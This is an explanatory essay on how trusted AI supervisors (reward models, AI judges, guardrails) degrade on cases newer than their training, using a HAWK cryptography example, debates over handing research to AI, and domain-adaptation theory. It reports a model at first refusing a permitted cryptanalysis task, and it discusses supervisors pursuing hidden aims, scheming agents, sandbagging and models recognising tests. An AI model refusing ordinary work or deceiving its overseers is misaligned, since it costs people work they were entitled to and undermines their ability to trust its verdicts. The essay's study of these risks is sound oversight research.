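# How well trusted AI supervisors judge situations newer than their training

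## What does it mean for an AI supervisor to be trusted, and what can change after its training?

An AI supervisor is a model that scores, approves, rejects or flags what other AI systems do. Developers use supervisors because AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people can review. A supervisor may decide which of two answers a chatbot learns to imitate, whether an agent's change to a program goes into the product, or whether a user gets a reply. Before relying on a supervisor, operators normally test it on cases whose right answers they know, but much of what it later judges is created after the test.

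### Reward models, AI judges and guardrails

A reward model takes in a prompt and a candidate response and puts out a score. Developers use the score to train another model, or to pick the best of several responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual ways of building one. Where a response is checkable, as in arithmetic or in code that must pass a test, the reward model can learn from examples labelled correct or incorrect. Where it is not, people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then minimises

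−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)),

where R is the model's score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give the preferred response a probability of 50%; a lead of two points gives it about 88%. Only the gap counts, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. To test the finished model, developers take pairs that were not in its training data and count how often the better response gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues caution that this accuracy may not match how well the model does its actual job, for instance when it has to choose among many responses instead of two.

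An AI judge is a language model asked for a verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the judge receives the item, the criteria, an instruction to assess items singly, in pairs or as a list, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict, and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Its verdicts can be inconsistent. For example, it may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them directly. Li and colleagues also note that good verdicts are hard to get without a reference answer in fields where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. The same difficulty applies to anything that happened after the judge's training. Testers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, including experts' if the task calls for them.

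A guardrail classifies a user's message, a model's reply or both as safe or unsafe, often using a written list of forbidden categories. It outputs either a label or a probability that the operator compares with a threshold. Testers run it on examples labelled by people and count the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a guardrail.

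### Validation and handoff

Validation means testing a supervisor against answers known to be right before relying on it. These answers are called the ground truth, though in practice they are whatever the testers treat as correct. Anyone can check the answer to a sum, but the ground truth for an essay's quality is somebody's opinion, and Li and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks when they apply it to human annotations. Ground truth also depends on when it was recorded, so an answer key from last year shows what was right, or what people thought was right, at that time.

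A trusted supervisor is one whose verdicts people act on without checking each one, because it did well in earlier tests. The handoff is the point at which they stop checking that kind of judgment themselves. An engineer who still clicks "approve" but no longer reads what he is approving has made the handoff, even if nobody announced it and the company's procedures still call for human review. A handoff can also be partial. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses deferring fully to AI systems on some tasks while people keep control of the rest, and predicts that this will matter well before any complete handoff. People hand off judgments largely because of cost and volume.

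Two more terms describe how a trusted supervisor can go out of date. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Coverage of events shortly before the cutoff is also incomplete, because people keep writing about an event for years and the model has only the first reports. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it now handles. A case unlike any of the old ones is out-of-distribution. A shift can happen without time passing, as when a hospital buys a supervisor that a bank had validated, but time produces shifts even if the supervisor stays in the same job.

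### Five things that can change

Facts and rules change after a supervisor is trained. For example, a tax authority raises an allowance in April, and a supervisor that checks an accounting agent's tax returns keeps applying last year's figure.

The systems that supervisors judge also change. Some supervisors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that experts disagree about whether developers will move to models that reason in their internal state instead of in text. If developers do, these supervisors will have no written reasoning to read.

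The questions can also change after training. A reward model that learned to score school mathematics may later receive research problems. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models still struggle when the questions change in subject or difficulty, and even when the reasoning is in a different format.

People who misuse AI systems change their tactics, often in direct response to the supervisor. Of the five changes, this is the one in which someone is deliberately looking for what the supervisor misses. For example, once a guardrail blocks plain requests for stolen card numbers, buyers start using a slang term that no supervisor was trained on.

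Finally, the standard for a right answer can change even when the facts do not. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, predicts that cryptography conferences which already ask authors for working code will also ask for proofs that a computer can check. An AI judge trained on past acceptances would then accept a paper that doesn't meet the new standard.

The tax return and the conference paper may be word-for-word identical to ones the supervisor handled correctly a year earlier, but the right answer has changed and nothing in the case shows it. Repeating the old validation test would not reveal the change, because its answer key still has the old answer. New systems, new questions and new tactics raise a different doubt. The old answers remain right, but the supervisor's skill may not extend to the new cases. Statisticians have formal names for these kinds of shift.

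### A worked example: the HAWK signature scheme

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a recipient check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers and entered it in a selection process at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This example places an invented supervisor in real events.

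A company has an AI judge review changes to its software. The judge's training data stops in January 2026. In February the company's engineers test it on 500 past changes whose correct verdicts they have already settled. It agrees with them on 480, and they stop reading its approvals. A developer then submits a change that signs the company's trial releases with HAWK-512, the smaller of the two full-strength versions of the HAWK signature scheme. Such a change is plausible because Bouncy Castle's *Package org.bouncycastle.pqc.crypto.hawk* provides HAWK code in a widely used cryptographic library. The company's rule allows a candidate scheme in a trial release only if NIST is still considering it and no attack that has held up under scrutiny brings its strength below what the designers claimed.

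In February, the right verdict was to approve. HAWK was in the second round and advanced to the third on 14 May (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). The specialist literature in the judge's training data also supported approval. A HAWK key rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in that lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits. They did not provide such a symmetry, and they concluded that HAWK's security was unaffected.

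Even in February, though, a good reviewer would have rejected a change that made HAWK the only signature on a shipped product. HAWK was not a standard. Researchers had broken one of its original mathematical assumptions in 2024, and the designers had amended it. In May 2026 NIST was still asking for a better understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", a phrase Preuß Mattsson (2026) quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* on the agency's public mailing list.

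The table follows the timeline that Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, gives for the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Right verdict on the trial release |
|---|---|---|
| February | HAWK is a second-round candidate with no successful attack on its claimed strength | Approve |
| 25 June | A paper conjectures a very fast attack | Approve or wait: nobody has tested the claim |
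| 5 July | Tests show that the conjectured attack is not fast | Approve |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes a different attack, with working code | Reject |
| 29 July | The designers withdraw HAWK | Reject, now on both conditions |

The July attack came from an AI system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a usable symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had described. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. According to Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, recovering a HAWK-512 key now takes no more than 2^108 elementary operations, down from 2^150, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, the figure fell from 2^288 to 2^182. Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength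 in half, though by these counts the exponent drops by rather less than half.

Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so "HAWK is broken" would have been a poor reason for the right verdict. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a weakened version the designers had released as a challenge. Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, notes that doubling the key size would in theory repair the scheme but sacrifice the efficiency that was its whole purpose. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, similarly says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The company's rule concerns claimed strength, and HAWK-512 failed that test on 28 July.

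To change its verdict from approval to rejection, the judge needed to know either that an attack covering HAWK-512 had appeared or that the designers had withdrawn the scheme. Neither fact was in its training data or the submitted code. To act on news of an attack, it would also have needed to tell a good claim from a bad one. In the June paper, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) conjectured that an attacker could recover keys in polynomial time, so that even large keys would give little protection. This was much worse than what Anthropic later found, and they wrote that they had not verified their assumptions by experiment. Saarinen built the algorithm with the help of AI models and tried it on toy versions of HAWK. It passed the critical step in 17 of 2,467 tries at the smallest size and in none of 51 tries at double that size. Nelson and colleagues then acknowledged a mistake in their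 counting. If a judge had rejected HAWK in June because of their paper, its verdict would have matched July's, but for a bad reason.

Official records were not quite enough either, because The Hacker News (2026) found that NIST still listed HAWK as a third-round candidate on 29 July, the day of the withdrawal. NIST's list, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, now includes the notice of withdrawal.

Anthropic had shared the attack privately with HAWK's designers in June. For some weeks, then, approving the change was wrong, although all the public evidence supported it. Anyone grading the judge's verdicts from that period has to decide whether to treat the public evidence or the actual facts as ground truth. The weakness already existed in February, and Green stresses that the attack combines tools that were already well known, so a strong enough judge could in principle have worked it out from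 the published papers, though hardly anyone would spend $100,000 on computing to review one software change. The withdrawal, by contrast, was a decision, so there was nothing to work out until the designers made it.

Suppose the developer submits the same change again in September. The judge has the same weights and the same information as in February, so it approves the change again. If the engineers repeat their validation test on the 500 old changes, the judge should again agree with them on about 480.

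### Competence and loyalty

The judge may have approved the change in September because it had no information about July. That would be a failure of competence, meaning the ability to judge correctly. It could also have had the information and approved a change it could tell was bad, because it was pursuing some other aim. That would be a failure of loyalty, meaning whether the supervisor is trying to judge correctly. Redwood Research likewise treats the capabilities and the alignment of AI systems as separate targets, with separate work to improve each.

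Competence and loyalty also need different tests. Researchers can test competence on new cases that have reliable answers. To test loyalty, they stage situations in which a model could misbehave and seem to get away with it. AISI found experts divided on how much this evidence is worth, as models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Deliberate underperformance and misjudgment can look alike from the outside. In the same project that produced the HAWK attack, Anthropic asked its model to improve on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first refused to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After several rounds of prodding, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Misjudgment, perhaps picked up from decades of papers reporting how hard AES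 is to break, explains the initial refusal at least as well as deliberate underperformance does, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the refusal was deliberate underperformance.

Competence is the subject here, and the supervisors in question are ones that do try to give the right verdict.

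## Why might people keep relying on an AI supervisor in situations it was never tested on?

The engineers in the HAWK example could have gone back to reading the judge's approvals once the summer's news broke. Many organisations wouldn't, because there would be too much to read. In a 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer imagined AI agents that finish 10,000 research tasks a day. Each task would take a person four hours, so one day's output would equal about twenty working years for one person.

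Volume explains why people stop checking, but they might also be right to stop. Somebody has to judge the new cases, and if the AI supervisor does it better than the available people, giving the job back to them makes things worse. Clymer has made this argument at length, as has Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI systems. Both write about letting AI systems take over the research meant to keep AI safe, which is a bigger job than supervision. But much of that job consists of judging other systems, including models that do not exist yet and that nobody can test a supervisor on beforehand.

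*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how such a plan might begin. Developers build agents that can run experiments and design evaluations, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Clymer regards scheming as the main danger, and Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with it separately, but ruling out scheming does not show that the agents are competent.

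### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

People hand off trust when they rely on an AI system not to do them serious harm, even though it could. They hand off decisions when the system decides by itself, or when a person approves whatever it recommends. For example, a programmer hands off trust when he lets a model write most of his code, knowing it could hide a security hole he would never find. He may still decide how the program is organised. If he later accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd, he has handed off those decisions too.

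When people stop checking a supervisor's verdicts, they are letting it decide for them, and they usually trust it to some degree. A supervisor can deserve that trust and still make bad decisions. A charity's board might hire a chief executive who never lies to them and would leave the day they asked, and then find that her appetite for risk has ruined the charity. The HAWK judge, which is honest but out of date, is a less dramatic example.

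The distinction between the two is unclear in practice. One critic of it pointed out that shareholders barely watch a company's employees, who could destroy the company if they all agreed to, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had "handed off trust". The critic preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how many different systems share the work. This seems a better way to describe most real supervisors, which people check only a little and check less each month.

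### Clymer's two conditions

Clymer would hand a task to AI agents if they are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the task, and also more trustworthy. Trustworthy here means that the agents are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the task is done. He compares the agents with people instead of asking whether the handoff is safe in absolute terms. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop reacting to alarms that go off too often, so an imperfect AI system can still lower the risk.

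Clymer's evidence for the capability condition resembles what employers collect. Experts would talk to the agents, watch them do ordinary work for some months, and give them a few long projects, such as rediscovering research that developers had withheld from their training. Clymer expects this to be relatively straightforward, but it is less so for a supervisor. Months of good verdicts show that it could judge the cases that came up in those months, whereas the condition concerns its future work.

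He expects more difficulty with the trust condition. He thinks good behaviour will last because safe behaviour usually survives small changes in the task, and if it collapsed, the most likely cause would be an intelligent adversary. This could be an outsider manipulating the agents, someone who had tampered with their training data, or the agents themselves, hiding their aims until the tests were over. He thinks a developer who has ruled these out can extrapolate from tests on similar tasks. Greenblatt similarly assumes that natural changes over time are unlikely, on their own, to make well-designed behavioural tests highly misleading, although he expects a massive difference between those tests and the job itself.

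This assumption is much more plausible for conduct than for knowledge. It would be surprising if a model that had followed instructions for a year started sabotaging work just because time had passed. However, a model could easily approve HAWK in September, and this happened without an adversary.

Another critic gave Clymer the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of a country's economy and mismanages it. The musician's earlier kindness was real, but he lacked a skill that his earlier life had never required. Clymer answered that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top human experts, and that agents who follow instructions need not reason about novel moral problems when the stakes are high. The critic replied that agents in charge of building their successors will be making decisions with or without instructions. Clymer is right that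 his capability condition covers the musician, but then that condition is the difficult one to show, and he thought it would be easy.

### Many small handoffs

Clymer describes three strategies. In a one-time handoff, a single AI system does all the remaining work, which for Clymer is creating a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In an iterated handoff, the system only has to produce a more capable successor that can be trusted to do the same. In the third strategy, developers build an AI adviser and ask it whether they should entrust either job to it. Clymer would ideally combine the three, partly because the developers may not know what the adviser should consider when it answers.

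The iterated handoff is his main answer to novelty. Tests on short tasks that people can check are weak evidence about how a system will handle a decade of research, so he proposes working up to it in steps. If developers have a system that can do what a good researcher would do in three months, many copies of it could together create and assess a system that can do six months' work. Copies of that system could then assess one that can do twelve months' work. Six doublings turn three months into sixteen years. Each system judges only a successor somewhat more capable than itself, so the distribution shift at each handoff stays small.

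Clymer acknowledges that small errors might build up from one handoff to the next, but he suggests that the agents would find and repair whatever the last change broke, unless the change was too large. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but goes over the rim after a hard one. He says he doesn't know whether real systems behave like this, but that AI agents could investigate it as well as human researchers could. He also wants the agents to differ from one another, since a single bad idea could spread through a population of identical copies.

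The analogy doesn't explain how anyone would notice the damage. Gravity returns the ball without anyone watching, but correcting a supervisor whose standards have slipped requires some evidence that they have. If its successor learned those standards from it, the two will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. The objection therefore stands until an experiment shows that such chains correct themselves. The size of each step may matter less than whether the chain keeps receiving reliable answers from outside.

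Another critic doubted that the steps would work at all. Some problems don't go faster with more workers, and two researchers with three months each can't replace one researcher with six, because each can pass on only part of what they have understood. The critic added that an organisation called Ought had tried roughly this years earlier and that it had not worked at all. Clymer largely conceded. He called the doubling scheme an illustration, and "probably" a very suboptimal one. He expected developers to train systems on automatically generated tasks with known answers, then add some training under human oversight at the end, and he expected the resulting systems to make their successors in much the same way. This approach avoids the objection, but it also removes much of the reason for thinking that every shift would be small.

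Developers can choose how much longer and harder the work gets from one model to the next, but no version of the scheme lets them choose how much the world changes. The right verdict on HAWK-512 went from approve to reject on one day in July, and more gradual handoffs would not have made that change any smaller.

### Greenblatt on deference

Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He would much prefer that developers gained more time first. But if they have run out of time, for example because a less careful rival is close behind, he thinks deferring to systems only a little above the minimum necessary ability is probably the best option left. People may therefore rely on a supervisor in situations it was never tested on, even though they know the tests are inadequate.

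Besides being skilled at AI research, the systems would have to handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety issues, and make good strategic choices in fields with little or no useful feedback. Greenblatt worries that ordinary commercial pressure won't produce these abilities. A company can quickly improve a model on tasks whose results are easy to measure, and its customers will reward it for doing so. It has little short-term reason to improve the model's judgment on questions whose answers arrive years later, or never. It could end up with a supervisor that has an excellent record on measurable tasks but no record on these questions.

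Poor feedback also makes testing harder. Greenblatt thinks developers could run a trial a fifth as long as the period for which they will rely on the system, so they would have to extrapolate only fivefold in duration. But where a project rests on philosophical or strategic reasoning, checking several years' worth of work may take people several years, or at least many months. To estimate how far good behaviour extends beyond training, he suggests that developers deliberately train a system with weaker oversight or on shorter tasks, test it on harder tasks that they can still check, and measure how fast its performance falls as the gap between training and testing widens. They would then extend the curve to tasks that nobody can check. He doubts that the measurements would be clean, but even a rough curve would be better evidence than a high score on familiar cases.

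New situations come with few examples, which suggests that an AI supervisor needs to learn from limited data as efficiently as a top human expert does. Greenblatt tentatively thinks it doesn't, because AI systems can compensate with more data and with structural advantages such as speed. But he acknowledges a counterargument, that deferring to AI involves fields where very little data exists. The more a tactic that appeared last week differs from older ones, the stronger this counterargument looks. A million examples of older tactics may not help a supervisor judge the new one, and the examples that would help have yet to accumulate. Still, Greenblatt has reason to hope he is right, because a system that learned as efficiently as the best experts, and from far more data than anyone meets in a lifetime, might soon be superhuman and much harder to hand over to safely.

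He thinks the first systems can be imperfect as long as they are in what he calls the Basin of Good Deference, meaning they are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend), wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the first systems start out well and have perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, he puts their chance of managing the risks at over 90%, though he adds a question mark to the figure. Staying in the basin would take continuing effort, and he leaves open whether that effort would be negligible or ten times what goes into making the systems more capable. A supervisor in this chain of successors has an unusually hard job because it must recognise judgment better than its own.

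### Can approval teach better judgment than the approvers have?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected to Clymer's plan with an imaginary essay contest. In 2020, a foundation that believes human-level AI is about thirty years away invites essays on what it is getting wrong. Its judges keep giving the prize to essays that assure them the danger is even smaller than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could train an AI on those decisions and get one that tells it the truth.

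Clymer replied in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), which attributes the worry to both Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and sums it up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". He would have graders assess how an agent reaches its view instead of the view itself, checking whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it spots the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions they have no strong feelings about, such as how student loan policies affect enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them debate before giving a joint answer. The people involved would not need to know the answer as long as they could recognise good reasoning.

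One commenter objected that graders will reward answers that look carefully reasoned, and that it takes time and expertise to tell whether they are. Another had found language models hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because finding their mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer responded that agents trained to find subtle errors will find them "insofar as humans identify the subtle mistakes they make". This concedes much of the objection, because both commenters had described such mistakes as hard for humans to identify.

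Even so, Yudkowsky's contest proves less than it seems to, because AI systems can learn from more than human approval. They can also learn from whether a forecast came true or a program passed its tests, whatever the graders thought. With this kind of feedback, an AI system can learn to judge better than the people who trained it. The objection still applies when events never show whether a verdict was right, or show it too late to be useful.

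Success on checkable tasks may still not carry over to uncheckable ones. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates work that people judge by a single number, work they judge by the ordinary methods of science and mathematics, and conceptual work, which they can judge by little except thinking about it. People's record with conceptual work is by far the weakest. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental safety research, which he hopes would then help people evaluate the rest. A commenter in the online discussion of the piece is more pessimistic, because developers can ultimately check an AI's capabilities against something like revenue, but can check its alignment only against human judgment, which may be faulty.

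Clymer also responds to this worry. He argues that an agent whose abilities do not carry over to complex tasks isn't yet catastrophically dangerous, so we can assume that they do carry over and concentrate on whether the agent will report its findings honestly. This may be reasonable for a research agent that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more able, but it does not work for a supervisor. A guardrail that can't assess a new tactic is dangerous because its ability failed to carry over, and people can use the tactic before the guardrail catches up. Clymer's replies don't answer this objection, which is the most important one for supervisors.

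Carlsmith also points out that people can automate a great deal while staying involved. They could let an automated process run ahead, evaluate its work as it appears, and step in only when they find a problem. People would then at least still judge some new cases, provided they can still tell good work from bad.

### Human supervisors face new situations too

People might keep relying on an AI supervisor because human experts are not tested on future situations either. The company's senior engineer qualified years ago, and in February she would probably have approved HAWK too. Her employer does not re-examine her every time a cryptographic scheme fails. If that is acceptable for her, it seems unfair to demand more of an AI judge that does better on the same work.

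The comparison holds in February but no longer does by September. The engineer hears about the attack from a colleague or reads the notice of withdrawal, and applies the news the next morning, while the AI judge does neither. If the engineer misses the news, her colleagues can find that out by asking why she approved the change, and she will remember what they tell her. People can question an AI judge too, and Clymer expects such conversations to supply much of the evidence about what AI systems can do. But telling the judge about the attack in one conversation doesn't improve its later reviews unless the operator adds the news to its instructions or retrains it.

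People also learn less from a trial period about an AI system than about a person. Greenblatt notes that people have long experience of how other people vary but far less of how AI systems do, and that developers may alter those systems more widely than human characters differ. An employer who sees a new reviewer handle fifty contracts carefully can reasonably guess how she will handle an unfamiliar one, but would have less basis for that guess if the reviewer were a model.

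Some of the differences favour the AI. Developers can give a model a thousand versions of one case, changing a single fact each time, which is far more than an employee would tolerate. They can also test what a particular way of weighing evidence would have predicted from the information available at an earlier date. But if one engineer misses the news about HAWK, the engineer at the next desk may have seen it, whereas a thousand copies of the same AI judge will all have missed it.

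The human skill that an AI supervisor is compared with can also decline. People who only review an AI's solutions get little practice at producing their own, and their comments can still sound competent long after their skill has faded. An AI supervisor could then meet Clymer's capability condition by a wider margin each year without improving.

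## Can accuracy on past cases guarantee accuracy on new ones?

It can, provided the past cases are a random sample from the same pool as the new ones. The judge in the HAWK example agreed with the engineers on 480 of 500 old changes, or 96%. If those 500 were a random sample from a pool that also includes every later change, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how much luck could have raised that score. With 95% confidence, the judge's accuracy on the whole pool is at least 90.5%. This holds regardless of how the judge works. But as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, the inequality and the usual guarantee no longer apply once the later cases come from a different distribution.

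Recent guarantees for language models have the same limit. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and proved minimum accuracies within 6–11% of the models' actual scores, which is impressive for models with billions of parameters. These minimums apply to new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. A guarantee for any other distribution requires labelled examples from it and is little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to those examples, which in practice means validating the model again.

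### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the supervisor sees and y the right verdict. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right verdict for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. Under label shift, the base rates of the verdicts, P(y), change, but the inputs that belong to each verdict, P(x | y), do not. For example, harmful messages might become more or less common but look the same as before. Under concept shift, the right verdict for a given input, P(y | x), changes.

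Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If half the test messages were harmful, about 95% of the messages it blocked were harmful. If only 1% of real messages are harmful, only about 15% of the messages it blocks will be. The operator can calculate this without labeling any new messages, and can even estimate the share of messages that are harmful from the share the guardrail blocks. If it blocks 22% of messages, then 20% are harmful, because 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. These calculations assume that new harmful messages resemble the old ones.

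The classical remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the old cases to match the new mix. Suppose a supervisor was right on 80% of legal questions and 98% of everything else, and legal questions made up 10% of its test. If they now make up 40% of its work, the testers count each old legal verdict four times and scale the others down, which lowers the expected accuracy from 96.2% to 90.8%. This doesn't work if the test had no legal questions, because there are no legal verdicts to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of many modern, high-dimensional problems, and adds that reweighted estimates can be very unstable even without gaps.

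Past data cannot correct concept shift, because the old answers are no longer right. The raised tax allowance is a clear example. New tactics, new models and harder questions are mostly covariate shift, but the old cases don't cover the new ones.

HAWK could count as either concept shift or covariate shift. If x is only the submitted code, the right answer to the same x changed in July, which is concept shift. If x also includes the latest news about HAWK, the September case is a new input and the company's rule for judging it hasn't changed, which is covariate shift. Giving a supervisor more information can therefore turn concept shift into covariate shift, but this helps only if the supervisor can judge the information.

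### The adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much can go wrong when a classifier trained on one distribution has to work on another. Let H be the set of rules that training could have produced, for instance every setting of one model's weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, and for every rule h in H,

error of h on new cases ≤ error of h on old cases + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

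The full version has a further allowance for finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The error on old cases is what validation estimates, here 4%.

The distance d uses the rules in H to compare old and new inputs. Two rules may disagree more often on the old cases than on the new ones, or less often. The distance d is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of rules. A change in the inputs that could not affect the output of any rule in H adds nothing to d.

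Estimating d takes no right answers. Researchers train a model to tell old inputs from new ones and look at how well it does. If it can only guess, the estimate is zero. If it is right 60% of the time on each group, half the distance comes to 0.2, and if it is right 90% of the time, 0.8. (Strictly, this method gives a lower estimate, and the guarantee needs an upper one, which is usually too hard to compute.)

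The last quantity, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares the supervisor with that best rule, called h\*. On a new case, the supervisor can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on new cases than on old ones. On an old case, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

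With a measured error of 4%, a half-distance of 0.2 and a joint error of 2%, the supervisor could be wrong on up to 26% of new cases. Engineers who measured 96% accuracy on past cases could therefore guarantee only 74% on new ones. If the half-distance were 0.8, they could guarantee only 14%, which is lower than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

Bounds calculated from real data are often too loose to predict the error. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews by training simple classifiers to tell favourable reviews of one type of product from unfavourable ones, then testing them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was already well above one half, so the bound couldn't predict the error. It was still useful for comparing product types, because classifiers trained on the more distant types made more errors on clothing.

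### Why nobody can measure the joint error in advance

Finding λ requires knowing how often the best joint rule errs on the new cases, which depends on having correct labels for them. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these labels wouldn't need to reuse an old classifier. They estimated that, for a simple classifier and a distance like those in the review experiments, once there are about 3,130 labelled new examples, adding old data, even an unlimited amount, would make training worse.

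For the reviews, they took λ to be negligible. They reasoned that "excellent" is praise whether the product is a novel or a deep fryer, so one rule should work for both. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowing what reviews are like, and the old data could not have confirmed it.

HAWK shows what happens when such an assumption fails. Developers' changes in September may look just like February's, so the distance is near zero, and the error on old changes is still 4%. But a rule based only on the code must give HAWK-512 the same verdict in both months, so it will be wrong in one of them. If HAWK appears in 1% of changes in each month, λ is at least 1%. If the right answer had changed for every case, λ would be at least 100%, even though both quantities the engineers can measure would look perfect.

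Some developers have tried to remove the distance between old and new cases by training a model to represent them so similarly that nothing can tell them apart. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, built a simple counterexample in which a model does this, has a small error on the old cases, and still fails on the new ones.

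Measuring the distance between old and new cases requires a sample of new inputs, but next year's cases don't exist yet when a supervisor is validated. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) derives a different bound for learners who have no access to the new data. That bound also contains a term for the discrepancy between old and new data, and according to the paper, nothing can be done about it during learning.

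### The impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can avoid these terms in general. Their result covers any learner given labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, however it processes them. They considered three assumptions: that the shift is pure covariate shift, that old and new inputs are close as measured by d, and that some rule in H does well on both. The last two together are enough for the learner to do well on new cases, as the bound implies. If either is missing, assuming covariate shift doesn't make up for it.

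The construction for a missing joint rule places cases along a line, and each rule in H makes a single cut, giving one verdict below it and the other above. The old cases sit at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and all are harmful. The new cases sit at 2, 4, 6 and so on. Any cut divides both groups in nearly the same proportions, so they count as close. No position occurs in both groups, so no input has changed its right answer, and covariate shift holds. Yet the new cases could all be harmful or all be harmless, and the learner receives identical data either way. Whatever it answers, its error rates on the new cases under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under one of them it gets at least half the new cases wrong.

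Text is rather like the odd and even positions, because two long messages are almost never identical. Data can therefore seldom contradict the assumption that the same input keeps the same right answer, so that assumption gives little protection.

Reweighting can also make accuracy worse. In one of their examples, adapted here to a guardrail, the guardrail gives each message a number between 0 and 1, passes those below a cut-off and blocks the rest. The old messages were spread evenly over the range, and only those between 0.7 and 0.9 were harmful. The best cut-off is 0.7, which wrongly blocks the harmless tenth of messages above 0.9. If every new message scores above 0.9, the result depends on whether the new messages are harmful. If they are harmless, the guardrail is wrong every time, and reweighting fixes it completely by using only the old messages above 0.9, which were also harmless.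 If they are harmful, the guardrail was already right every time, and reweighting makes it wrong every time. The operator sees the same data in both cases, so can't tell from it whether reweighting will help.

These are worst cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines, and *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that well-chosen assumptions make useful guarantees possible. A spam filter can work for a new user because people largely agree about what spam is. So an operator who wants a guarantee for new cases needs to know something about how they relate to the old ones. I don't expect anyone to know much about how an attacker's next tactic will relate to past ones.

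### Novel cases inside an average

A supervisor can have high average accuracy and still judge novel cases poorly. Suppose it is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of novel ones, and that these rates stay fixed. If q is the share of novel cases, its overall accuracy is 0.95(1 − q) + 0.60q.

| Novel share of cases | Overall accuracy | Share of errors that fall on novel cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.3% | 14% |
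| 5% | 93.3% | 30% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 47% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 67% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 77% |

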